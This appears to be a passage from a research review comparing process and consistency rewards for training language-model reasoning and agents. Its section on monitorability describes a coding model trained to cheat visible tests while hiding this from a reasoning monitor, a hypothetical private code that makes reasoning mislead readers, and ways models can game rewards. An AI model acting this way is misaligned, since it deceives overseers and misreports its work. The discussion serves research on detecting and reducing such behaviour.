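Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems, once with an outcome reward and once with the rubric score instead. They then had each model attempt problems from four benchmarks many times. Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts reaches the right answer. The verified version also requires Gemini to judge that attempt's reasoning sound.

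On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% after outcome training and 62.6% after rubric training. The gap between standard and verified results narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points, which puts the standard figures at about 58% and 84%. The rubric-trained model therefore found correct answers to more problems and justified them better. Pass@1024 counts a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts succeeds, so it is a poor measure of how often a single answer is sound.

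With so many attempts, even a small error rate in the judge could matter. Gemini passed 9 of the 304 solutions that human graders had found unsound, or about 3%. If its errors were independent, there would be about a 60% chance that Gemini would pass at least one of a model's 30 unsound solutions to a problem. But 8 of those 9 solutions came from the outcome-trained model, so these errors probably don't explain the rubric-trained model's advantage. Gemini more often rejected solutions that the humans considered sound. It did so for 93 of 555, at similar rates for the two models.

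The types of unsound reasoning changed as well:

| Type | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, but the table excludes any solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Mang and colleagues excluded these solutions because they wanted to study faults that the rubric could have caught. The count therefore omits faults that the rubric missed, and the true reduction could be smaller because rubric training could have made those faults more common.

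The paper attributes the increase in harmless errors to more detailed working. In one problem, the same transformation is applied to a point six times, and the model must find where the point started. The outcome-trained model mistook the parts of one transformation for whole transformations and got the right answer by coincidence. The rubric-trained model correctly derived that two applications return the point to its starting position, so six do too. It then checked its answer by working through all six and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3), an error that did not affect the validity of its derivation.

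The rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions. Mang and colleagues argue that it was not simply exploiting length, since longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass verification (correlation −0.24). This is weak evidence, because harder problems tend to produce both longer solutions and more failures. Comparing long and short solutions to the same problem would be more informative.

The method depends heavily on a stronger model, Gemini, which wrote the rubrics and supplied the training scores. The researchers discarded problems on which Gemini's answer differed from the reference answer, and they could not use the method on problems too hard for Gemini. They tested only mathematics, mostly with a 4-billion-parameter model, although an 8-billion-parameter model showed the same overall trends.

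### Fixed rules of a domain

Some professional tasks already have a list of required steps. For example, when medical researchers combine the results of clinical trials in a systematic review, they assess each trial's risk of bias, the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result. The standard tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, divides this assessment into areas. According to *ROBoto2* (2025), each area has three to seven questions and a flowchart that turns the answers into a rating.

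Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, used such lists to build what they call Verifiable Process Reward Models. Despite the name, a program does the scoring by comparing each step with a stored answer. To assess whether a trial assigned patients to groups randomly, for example, the model has to complete four steps:

1. Does the trial report how it randomised patients?
2. Was the method random?
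3. Could anyone predict the next assignment?
4. Were there signs of imbalance between the groups?

A trial that does not report its method is rated moderate risk. Otherwise, a non-random method makes the rating high, a predictable sequence makes it moderate, and a likely imbalance makes it high. A trial with none of these problems is rated low risk.

The model's prompt lists the names of the steps and the allowed answers. The reward is:

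R = Σₜ (w₁ · nameₜ + w₂ · answerₜ) + outcome

Here nameₜ measures whether the model performed the expected step at position t, answerₜ measures whether it gave the expected answer, and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. If all the weights and scores are 1, a complete, correct assessment of randomisation earns 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 points. A model that stops after two correct steps but gives the right rating earns 5. The missing steps lower the reward by 4 points without a judge having to detect them.

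The comparison is mechanical, but a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the stored answers. It received each trial with its correct rating and wrote step answers to justify that rating, so it could have worked backwards. Two master's students checked 20 cases and judged 96.7% of the answers correct. This is encouraging, but 20 cases is a small sample from a training set of more than 3,000 assessments. The reward also ignores the explanation between a step's name and its answer, so a model could give the correct step answers without useful reasoning.

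Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 1,846 assessments from 48 reviews. They report F1 averaged over the possible ratings.

| Training reward | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.9% | 31.6% |
| Outcome only | 81.5% | 70.2% |
| Outcome and steps judged by a general language model | 78.2% | 56.1% |
| Outcome and steps judged by a medical process reward model | 76.8% | 53.4% |
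| Outcome and step names | 83.1% | 71.8% |
| Outcome, step names and step answers | 87.9% | 76.7% |
| Step names and step answers, without outcome | 40.2% | 35.3% |

Rewarding the presence of the steps raised F1 by only 1.6 points over the outcome reward alone, and rewarding correct answers to the steps raised it by another 4.9. A penalty for skipping may therefore have little effect if a model can avoid it by writing the right headings. The step rewards did badly without an outcome reward, and both learned judges did worse than the outcome reward alone.

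The gains were smaller on two other sets of assessments, where F1 rose from 58.0% to 58.5% and from 45.1% to 47.2%. On the main test set, the trained model's rating matched the one the official rules would give for its own step answers in 89.5% of cases. The best of three much larger untrained models reached 50.7%, but without a figure for the outcome-trained model it is hard to tell how much the step rewards contributed. *AutoForest* (2026), a tool for summarising medical studies, avoids such mismatches by having a model answer the questions and then applying the official rules to get the rating.

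This approach works only when both the steps and their format are predictable. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first trains a model on examples with a regular structure, so that a program can extract individual claims and compare them with known facts. Researchers have had trouble finding useful rules for less regular tasks. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports testing several process rewards, including rules that matched intermediate values, on three sizes of model and two datasets. None helped, and the rewards that seemed plausible for linear algebra differed greatly from those for logical inference.

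### A reference solution

Many questions have a known answer but no rubric or official procedure. For these, *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Probabilistic Process Supervision, a method in which the model being trained writes its own reference solution.

During training, the model sees the question with its correct answer and writes several chains of reasoning. A program keeps the chain that makes the correct answer most probable. It then compares ordinary rollouts, written without seeing the answer, with this reference. It cuts each rollout into parts of equal length and scores every part except the last as follows:

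r(zᵢ) = maxₜ [log p(sₜ | q, pᵢ) − log p(sₜ | q, masked pᵢ)]

Here q is the question, pᵢ is the rollout up to and including part zᵢ, and sₜ is the rest of the reference from point t onwards. The score measures how much the rollout so far raises the probability of some remaining stretch of the reference. If that stretch has a probability of 0.2 with the rollout's text hidden and 0.6 with it shown, the score is log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. The last part's score is the log probability of the correct answer given the whole chain. The program averages the scores, giving later parts more weight so that the model can explore at the start.

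This formula does not measure coverage, because it uses whichever stretch of the reference fits best. A rollout that skips the subtraction can still match the stretch that begins with the division. Rollout B may even score well, since the words "so the answer is 9" make the correct answer almost certain and bring the last score close to its maximum of zero.

The method uses these process scores only when every rollout in a group fails to reach the right answer. If any rollout succeeds, every correctly formatted rollout in the group receives only its outcome reward. Rollouts A, B and D would therefore get the same reward, and B would not be penalised for skipping steps.

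The method improved accuracy when Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions that require arithmetic or sorting based on a passage of text. Average accuracy, as scored by three automatic judges, was 70.7%, compared with 68.4% for the same training without the process score. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 74.4% to 77.3%. On medical questions, the smaller model reached 24.3%, compared with 22.9% for the best alternative.

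Accuracy depended on the quality of the reference. When Zhong and colleagues picked it at random from the candidate chains, accuracy fell to 66.2%, below the result with no process score. When they added the process score to the outcome reward in every group, which would have affected rollouts with correct answers too, accuracy was 69.9%. These tests measured only final answers, so they do not show whether either version made the reasoning more complete.

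### A valid solution that omits an expected step

A reward for completeness should not penalise a solution for taking an unusual route. In the pen problem, a model could share out all 96 pens before removing the faulty ones. Each of the 9 schools would get 10, with 6 left over. Subtracting the 15 faulty pens uses up those 6 and one from each school, so each school gets 10 − 1 = 9. This derivation is complete even though the model never calculates 96 − 15 = 81.

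| Standard | Rollout B | Sharing out the pens first |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Loses marks | Gets full marks if the criteria allow other methods |
| Fixed list of steps | Loses marks | Wrongly loses marks for the missing subtraction |
| Reference solution, as in Probabilistic Process Supervision | No penalty | No penalty |

The unusual solution meets the criterion "accounts for the faulty pens" but not "finds that 81 pens work". The instructions to Gemini are designed to prevent criteria like the second. The trained scorer could still make the mistake, and Mang and colleagues warn that it may undervalue new but valid reasoning because it stays fixed while the model it scores improves. They did not separately test it on valid solutions that use unusual methods.

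Checking against a fixed list of steps is the method most likely to penalise a solution wrongly. This is less of a problem in medical assessment, where following the procedure is part of the task, but even there a required step can be unnecessary. For example, if a trial does not report how it randomised patients, the RoB 2 rules give a moderate rating whatever the answers to the other three questions. A model that stopped after that answer would have justified its rating, but it would be penalised if the stored solution contained all four steps. Human reviewers have more freedom, as they can change the rating the rules produce (*RoBIn*, 2024).

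Probabilistic Process Supervision would not penalise the unusual solution, because its answer is correct. It could still discourage the same approach on a problem where every rollout fails. An opening that shares out 96 pens would probably not make a reference solution that continues with 96 − 15 much more likely, so it could score below a more familiar opening.

Formal proof checkers can detect gaps without a list of the expected steps. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, accepts any proof that follows its logical rules and rejects one with a gap. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses Lean's check of each command in a proof as a process reward, which did better than an outcome reward in most of the settings tested. But the solution has to be written in Lean, and a single Lean command can carry out a long calculation automatically,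 so a complete proof can still show a human reader very little of the work.

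## Scores for consistency between reasoning and answer

The reasoning in a rollout can lead to one answer while the final answer is different. In the pen problem, the reasoning in rollout D gives about 7.9, but the final answer is 9. A consistency score measures whether two parts of a rollout agree, in this case the reasoning and the answer. The four rollouts show that consistency is separate from correctness and coverage.

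| Rollout | Correct answer | Coverage | Reasoning and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3/3 | Yes |
| B | Yes | 1/3 | No contradiction |
| C | No | 1/3 | Yes |
| D | Yes | 1/3 | No |

C passes because its false subtraction does lead to 8. B is harder to classify. It passes any test that looks only for contradiction, because nothing in "12 × 8 = 96, so the answer is 9" contradicts the answer 9, but it could fail a stricter test of whether the reasoning supports the answer.

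A model can also reason correctly and then give a wrong answer. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model did this in 18.4% of its responses to questions about videos. In another 2.5%, it gave a correct answer after flawed reasoning. Making answers match the reasoning could therefore improve accuracy too.

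### How probable the reasoning makes the answer

In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL to choose what the person should do next in first-person videos of everyday tasks. After ordinary GRPO training, GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning adequately supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. In one response, the reasoning suggests moving a golf ball to the tee, but the answer is to hit the ball with the club.

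GRPO-CARE adds a bonus that depends on a second copy of the model, called the reference model. The reference model starts out identical to the model in training. Every ten steps, its parameters move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones, so after 1,000 steps the original parameters would still make up about 61% of the mixture. The bonus works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of rollouts, and a program scores their answers.
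2. The program keeps the rollouts that score at least the group average. If answers score 1 or 0, these are the correct ones.
3. The reference model reads the question and the reasoning of each remaining rollout. The program records the average probability p that it gives to the tokens of the answer.
4. The program reduces any p above 0.95 to 0.95. It then averages these values and subtracts 0.01 to get a threshold.
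5. Each remaining rollout at or above the threshold earns a bonus of 0.5.

In symbols, for an answer a with |a| tokens:

p = (1 / |a|) · Σᵢ P_ref(aᵢ | question, reasoning, a₁, ..., aᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the reference model gives the answer 9 a probability of 0.98 after the reasoning in A, 0.95 after B and 0.30 after D. The capped values are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, and the threshold is about 0.72.

| Rollout | Capped p | Reward | Old advantage | New advantage |
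|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.5 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| B | 0.95 | 1.5 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| C | none (wrong answer) | 0 | −1.73 | −1.63 |
| D | 0.30 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 |

Training no longer reinforces the mismatch in D, but it reinforces the skipped steps in B more strongly than before.

Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy, which they thought restricted the reasoning too much. They tested several versions on familiar kitchen scenes and on a harder set with new places and tasks:

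| Training | Accuracy, familiar scenes | Accuracy, new places and tasks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 55.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus proportional to p | 56.6% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Bonus if the reference model reaches the correct answer itself | 55.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

Removing the drift penalty accounts for about half of the gain in consistency and 4.6 of the 6.7 points of accuracy gained on the harder set. The version with the highest consistency was less accurate on both sets than the one with no consistency reward. Chen and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the reference model's answers.

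The bonus takes fairly little compute because the reference model only scores existing text, and GRPO with a drift penalty already requires a similar pass.

A model can also earn the bonus simply by stating its answer in the reasoning. If the reasoning includes "so the answer is 9", the reference model only has to repeat the number. Chen and colleagues cap p to stop training from pushing it artificially high, and give the bonus only for correct answers to avoid rewarding reasoning that is "consistent-but-wrong". The cap removes any benefit from raising p from 0.95 to 0.99, but a model can still reach 0.95 by stating the answer.

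### Shuffling the answer options

Huang and colleagues propose Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning, a method for multiple-choice questions. The model writes its reasoning and picks an option. A program then shuffles the options, shows the model the same question and reasoning, and has it pick again. Reasoning that establishes the content of the answer should still lead to the right option, but reasoning that ends "thus the answer is (C)" may now point to the wrong one.

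The method adds a consistency reward to the ordinary reward. If a correct first answer earns 1 and we leave out the rewards for format and length, the totals are:

| First answer | Second answer | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

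If the pen problem offered 8, 9, 10 and 12 as options, the arithmetic in D would probably lead the model to pick 8 the second time, so D would lose only 0.1. The method has a much larger effect on sound reasoning that precedes a wrong first answer, because that reasoning earns 0.9 if the second answer is right.

A test of different reward values suggests that the penalty for mismatches like D contributes little. On MMVU, a set of questions about videos, accuracy was 60.8% with GRPO and 65.6% with the full method. When Huang and colleagues raised the 0.9 reward to 1, which removes the difference between the first two rows, accuracy was still 64.5%. Lowering it to 0.8, which strengthens the penalty, gave 63.7%.

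The training made answers more stable. On MMVU, the model gave the same answer after shuffling in 74.6% of cases, compared with 49.8% after GRPO. On TempCompass, another video benchmark, the figure rose from 10.4% to only 17.3%, so most answers still changed. Agreement between reasoning and answer on MMVU, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, was 82.3% before reinforcement learning, 79.7% after GRPO and 82.8% after the new method. By this measure, the method did little more than reverse a small decline. Human experts found a similar pattern, but they checked only 50 responses per benchmark, so each response changes the result by two percentage points.

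Generating the second answer increased training time by 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours. The model generates only a new answer, not new reasoning, and Huang and colleagues note that reusing computation from the first pass could save more time.

Shuffling the answer options discourages a model from stating only an option's letter, but not from stating its content. "So the answer is 9" still identifies the same answer wherever the 9 moves, so B gets the full reward. The published version also works only on questions with answer options. Huang and colleagues suggest rewording the question instead, which would extend the test to other kinds of problem but would still let a model earn the reward by just stating the answer.

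### Comparing the reasons with the verdict

When a task has only two possible answers, a program can try to infer from the reasons which answer they support. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the actions, such as clicking a button, that another model proposes when operating a computer. The judge writes its reasons and then answers "Yes" if the action is right or "No" if it is wrong. When trained with ordinary GRPO, it sometimes wrote reasons in favour of an action and then answered "No".

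Consistency-Preserving GRPO adds a reward for agreement between the two. A program counts the words and phrases in the reasons that appear on a positive list, such as "relevant" and "valid", and those on a negative list, such as "incorrect" and "error":

s = positive count − negative count

If s is above zero, the program treats the reasons as a "Yes", and if it is below zero, as a "No". When the counts are equal, a separate language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the reasons and the program takes whichever verdict that model finds more probable. The consistency score is 1 if the inferred verdict matches the one given and 0 otherwise. The total reward is:

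R = 0.9 · accuracy + 0.05 · format + 0.05 · consistency

A correct verdict with contradictory reasons therefore earns far more than a wrong verdict with matching reasons. But the consistency score can still matter despite its small weight. In the groups of 16 that Wu and colleagues used, if one rollout differs from the rest only in that its verdict contradicts its reasons, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of about −3.87, the same as a lone failure gets under an outcome reward.

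Consistency rose from 90.5% with ordinary GRPO to 99.6%, while accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.3%. The drop in accuracy amounts to six verdicts in a test set of 738 examples, too few to show that the reward harmed accuracy. The consistency figures are harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues used the same score for training and evaluation. A model could raise the score by using words from the right list, even if its reasons became no clearer. An independent judge could have distinguished clearer reasons from a mere change in wording.

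Counting words takes almost no compute, and the program needs the second model only for ties. But the count doesn't reflect how the words relate to each other. Suppose the reasons are "The button is relevant and the click is valid, but the user has already submitted the form, so a second click would be an error." The count is two positive words to one negative, so the program infers "Yes" although the reasons support "No". A model can also pass by writing "This action is valid" and answering "Yes" without examining the screen.

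### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

These three methods each depend on a correct answer, a set of options or a list of words. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that needs no labels or monitor. The reward is higher when the model's reasoning makes its output more probable than reasoning from other rollouts on the same prompt does.

The program takes the output of each rollout and measures its probability after every chain of thought in the group. For rollout i, with reasoning zᵢ and an output oᵢ of |oᵢ| tokens, the reward is:

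rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) · [log P(oᵢ | prompt, zᵢ) − log((1 / n) · Σₖ P(oᵢ | prompt, zₖ))]

Here n is the number of rollouts in the group. The average of the undivided difference estimates mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. With plausible probabilities for the pen problem and answers of one token, the calculation looks like this:

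| Rollout | Probability of 9 after its reasoning | Probability of 8 after its reasoning | Its own answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 9 | +0.54 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.02 | 9 | +0.51 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.93 | 8 | +0.87 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.60 | 9 | −0.64 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.39 | | |

For example, the reward for A is log(0.98 / 0.57). D gets a low reward because its answer is less probable after its own reasoning than it is, on average, after the reasoning in the other responses. C gets the highest reward because its answer is unusual in the group and its reasoning predicts that answer well. The reward does not depend on correctness, so C is not penalised for its wrong answer.

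The program also treats all rewards above the group's 75th percentile as equal, so training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It limits how far the model can change which outputs follow a given chain of thought. Without this limit, a model could develop a private code in which it always writes honest-looking reasoning before cheating and describes cheating before honest work. If each case occurred half the time, the reasoning would predict the output perfectly and the mutual information would be one bit, but the text would mislead readers.

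The most relevant experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes programs. The researchers had first trained it to pass the tests it could see and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. It often described a general solution and then wrote a program that only worked on the visible tests, so its reasoning and output did not match. The table shows how often it cheated this way, how often its programs passed all the tests, and how well a monitor detected the cheating from the reasoning.

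| Training | Cheated | Passed all tests | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Information reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The second and fourth versions wrote reasoning of about the same length, so length doesn't explain the improvement. When the starting model wrote programs from the trained model's reasoning, 47.6% passed all the tests, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The training had mostly changed the reasoning, which led to better programs. But the monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining cheating.

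In another experiment, closer to the problem of skipped steps, Anwar and colleagues trained the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS to shorten its reasoning. This lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable the reasoning was from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on hard science questions. The information reward recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. A reward for longer reasoning was competitive, so this is weak evidence that predicting the output restores missing steps in particular.

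The method needs no extra rollouts, because GRPO already samples a group. But the program has to score every output after every chain of thought, so a group of 16 requires 256 scores instead of 16, and doubling the group size quadruples the number of scores. This takes a lot of compute when outputs are long.

### Copying the answer into the reasoning

A model can raise its information reward simply by copying the output into its reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced the reward in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). They expected copying to be rare because language models tend to reason step by step and have not fully determined the output when they write the reasoning. However, a model may already have determined the output if it can answer the question from memory, so the second reason is weak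 in those cases.

They also point out that copying does not help if every rollout gives the same answer. When all the chains of thought predict 9 equally well, each rollout gets a reward of zero. But copying can help when answers differ, as in the pen example, where B earns +0.51 largely by stating its conclusion.

To test the risk, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions under three sets of instructions. One set was ordinary. In another, they told the model that predictable answers earn reward, and in the third they described the formula and how to exploit it.

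| Instructions | Reasoning with at least two copies of the answer | Estimated information | Judged completeness (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8% | 0.051 | 3.81 |
| Predictable answers earn reward | 55.1% | 0.064 | 3.52 |
| Formula and how to exploit it | 26.0% | 0.058 | 3.81 |

A judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in at most about 1% of rollouts, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that the instructions made no meaningful difference to the information score. But with the second set of instructions, copying became common, the score was about 26% higher and the reasoning was less complete. The team did not train a comparison model with those instructions and an ordinary reward, so it is unclear how much of the copying the information reward caused.

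The October experiments provide stronger evidence that copying explains little of that improvement. Copies of the output appeared in 34.7% of the trained coding model's reasoning, but deleting them reduced the share of cheating that the monitor detected only from 37.4% to 35.6%. On the science and mathematics questions, though, the program searched for the complete final response, including formatting, so it would probably not count a plain "so the answer is 9". These checks also measured what a reader can learn from the reasoning, not whether the model showed every step.

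### Why consistency cannot penalise skipping

A short chain of thought is consistent if its conclusion matches the answer. Rollout B earns the bonus in GRPO-CARE, survives shuffling and predicts its own output. The equivalent in Wu and colleagues' task, "This action is valid. Yes", passes the word count. Longer reasoning can even be riskier for the model, because each calculation it writes could contradict the answer. If a consistency reward were the only addition to the outcome reward, a model could respond to the mismatch in D by deleting the bad arithmetic instead of correcting it.

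Removing the answer from the reasoning before computing the score, as the Sufficiency of Reasoning measure does, partly solves this problem. B would then contain only 12 × 8 = 96, but a capable scoring model could still infer the missing steps. The reward therefore also needs a separate check that every required step is present and correct.

A consistency score can detect errors that a coverage check misses. For example, a model could write all three calculations correctly, end with 81 ÷ 9 = 9 and then answer 8. Its coverage would be complete, but the consistency score would show that the answer does not match the reasoning. Training could then correct the answer without penalising the calculations.

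## Scores for consistency between a plan and its execution

A model that plans before it acts supplies its own list of required steps, so no one has to write a rubric. Planning is common in agents, which are language models that work through a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing a file. A program can compare the plan with the actions and count any planned step that the agent never took as skipped.

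Suppose a model plans to find the total number of pens, subtract the faulty ones and share the rest among the schools. If it then writes rollout B, it has carried out only one of the three planned steps. How useful this check is depends on the plan. The model should not follow a wrong plan, and if the plan is just "work out the answer", rollout B fulfils it.

### Measuring compliance with a plan

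In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 software repair attempts by SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases: navigation (finding the relevant code), reproduction (writing a test that triggers the bug), patch (editing the code) and validation (testing the repair). The developers wrote this plan, but the same measures of consistency work for a plan that a model writes itself.

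A program assigns each action to a phase, then calculates three scores:

phase compliance = planned phases that occur / planned phases

order compliance = planned phases that occur in the right order / planned phases

phase fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + unplanned phases that occur)

For the order score, the program takes the planned phases in order and lists the position where each first occurs. It then finds the longest increasing subsequence, the largest selection of those positions that rises from left to right. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores.

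For example, suppose an agent writes a test for the bug, opens the relevant files, runs the project's existing tests, edits the code and submits its work. Navigation first occurs at position 2, reproduction at 1 and patch at 4. Validation never occurs, and running the existing tests is not part of the plan. The longest increasing subsequence of 2, 1, 4 has two members.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
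|---|---|---|
| Phase compliance | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| Order compliance | 2 / 4 | 0.50 |
| Phase fidelity | 4 / 5 | 0.80 |
| Overall | ∛(0.75 × 0.50 × 0.80) | 0.67 |

The missing validation phase lowers the first two scores. However, a single action is enough to mark a phase as present, so a test that checks almost nothing counts as much as a thorough one.

Liu and colleagues tried eight versions of the instructions on 497 software issues. In one version, the agent received the standard plan again every five steps. The table shows the results for issues the agent solved and those it did not.

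| Model | Phase compliance, solved | Phase compliance, unsolved | Overall, solved | Overall, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may comply better. Low scores also have different causes. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy issues, whose descriptions probably already showed where the bug was, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have had a technical problem. Under several other versions of the plan, many of its attempts ended early, with phases left undone, because it wrote commands in the wrong format.

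All four models solved fewer issues without a plan, and repeating the plan raised success for all four. Even so, Liu and colleagues advise against training agents to maximise compliance, because an agent may have good reason to adapt its plan.

### Word overlap between the plan and the reasoning

In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that take several searches. In one example, the model has to find who designed the ship used by the leader of the first team to cross the interior of Greenland. It plans three sub-questions, about the leader, the ship and the designer. For each one, it then writes a thought, runs a search and summarises the results.

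The plan score compares each planned sub-question pₖ with the matching thought tₖ:

S = (1 / K) · Σₖ F1(pₖ, tₖ)

K is the number of sub-questions. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. In the Greenland example, the second planned step is "Determine the name of the ship used by this team leader", and the matching thought is "Next, I need to determine the name of the ship used by Fridtjof Nansen". The two texts have 25 words in total and share 8, so F1 is 16 / 25, or 0.64.

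If S is above 0.25, the plan reward is 1. Otherwise it equals S. The total reward is:

R = answer score, if the answer score is above 0

R = 0.1 · format reward + 0.1 · plan reward, if the answer score is 0

The answer score also measures word overlap, but with the correct answer. Qian and colleagues apply the plan reward only to completely wrong answers so that it does not disturb training on answers that are at least partly right.

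The threshold of 0.25 discourages copying, since closer wording earns nothing more above it. When Qian and colleagues used S itself as the reward, a 3-billion-parameter model began to copy its plan into its thoughts word for word, and training collapsed after about 90 steps. Higher thresholds also lowered the model's accuracy on questions that need several searches:

| Plan reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
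| Full reward above 0.25 | 37.0% |
| Full reward above 0.5 | 36.5% |
| Full reward above 0.75 | 35.2% |
| None | 35.3% |

The plan reward therefore added 1.7 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for a version already trained to follow instructions. Across 12 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the full method beat a similar method without plans by an average of 5.3 points. But the full method also includes a stage in which each model imitates 4,500 filtered examples of planning and searching, so the reward accounts for only part of that gain. Without this stage, one model learned to write plans in the right format, followed by generic thoughts that had little to do with them.

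The plan reward only weakly penalises skipped steps. Suppose an agent carries out two of three planned steps, each with an F1 of 0.64, and the missing step counts as zero. S is then 0.43, which still earns the full plan reward. The plan reward also does not apply when the answer is right, so an agent that skips a step and still answers correctly loses nothing.

### The share of scheduled tools that the agent ran

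Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, use the opposite condition, so a plan earns reward only if the answer does too. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search a large library of software tools and use the ones it finds. Its plan lists the tools it will use, which of them need another tool's output, and the order in which to run them. The plan score is:

G · L₁ · (0.1 + 0.2 · L₂ + 0.2 · L₃ + 0.5 · L₄)

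- L₁ is 1 if the agent's searches returned every tool on the list, and 0 otherwise.
- L₂ is 1 if the plan correctly states which tools depend on others, and 0 otherwise.
- L₃ is 1 if the planned order respects those dependencies, and 0 otherwise.
- L₄ is the share of scheduled tools that the agent ran successfully, each after the tools it depends on.
- G is the reward for the answer, with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1.

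L₄ measures coverage directly. If a plan schedules four tools and the agent runs only three, L₄ is 0.75. If the plan is otherwise correct, the score is 0.875 · G, so the omission lowers the score by 0.125 when G is 1. A language model judges the answer, giving it 1.5 if it is complete and well supported, 0.5 if it is accurate but incomplete, and 0 or −0.5 if it is worse. The same plan would therefore score about 0.44 with an incomplete answer and 0 with a bad one.

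Yue and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see how much each contributed:

| Training | Tasks completed, ToolBench | Tasks completed, API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.7% | 24% |
| No plan score | 44.6% | 18% |
| Plan score without the condition on the answer | 40.6% | 20% |

API-Bank has only 50 tasks, so one task changes the result by two percentage points. On ToolBench, which has 765 tasks, using the unconditional plan score gave worse results than using none. Yue and colleagues attribute this to plans that can be internally consistent but omit tools the task needs. The experiment removed all four parts of the plan score together, so it does not show how much L₄ contributed by itself.

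The fully trained model also did well against larger ones. With two attempts at each task, it completed 59.9% of ToolBench, compared with 55.5% for the best alternative, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

### Matching a reference plan

In Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, the reward depends on the plan alone. A 7-billion-parameter planner lists the steps of a task and chooses a tool for each one. A separate model then carries out the steps in order. If the reference plan has m steps, the planner earns 1/m for each position where its tool matches the reference. Suppose the reference plan uses tools A, B, C and D:

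| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 |
| A, B | 0.5 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1 |
| B, C, D | 0 |

A plan that stops early loses reward for every missing step. A plan that omits the first step loses all the reward, because each remaining tool is in the wrong position. Extra steps at the end do not change the reward, although Wang and colleagues describe it as penalising plans that are too long.

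The method solved 56.5% of tasks on ToolHop, a set of questions that require several tools in sequence. A model of the same size that learned by imitating examples solved 46.2%. When Wang and colleagues replaced the plan reward with a reward for final success only, the result fell to 23.4%. The untrained model solved 9.8%, so most of its attempts would have earned nothing under that reward, which may explain why it learned so little. The trained planner's plans also helped GPT-4o, which solved 49.0% of the tasks by itself and 55.5% when it followed them.

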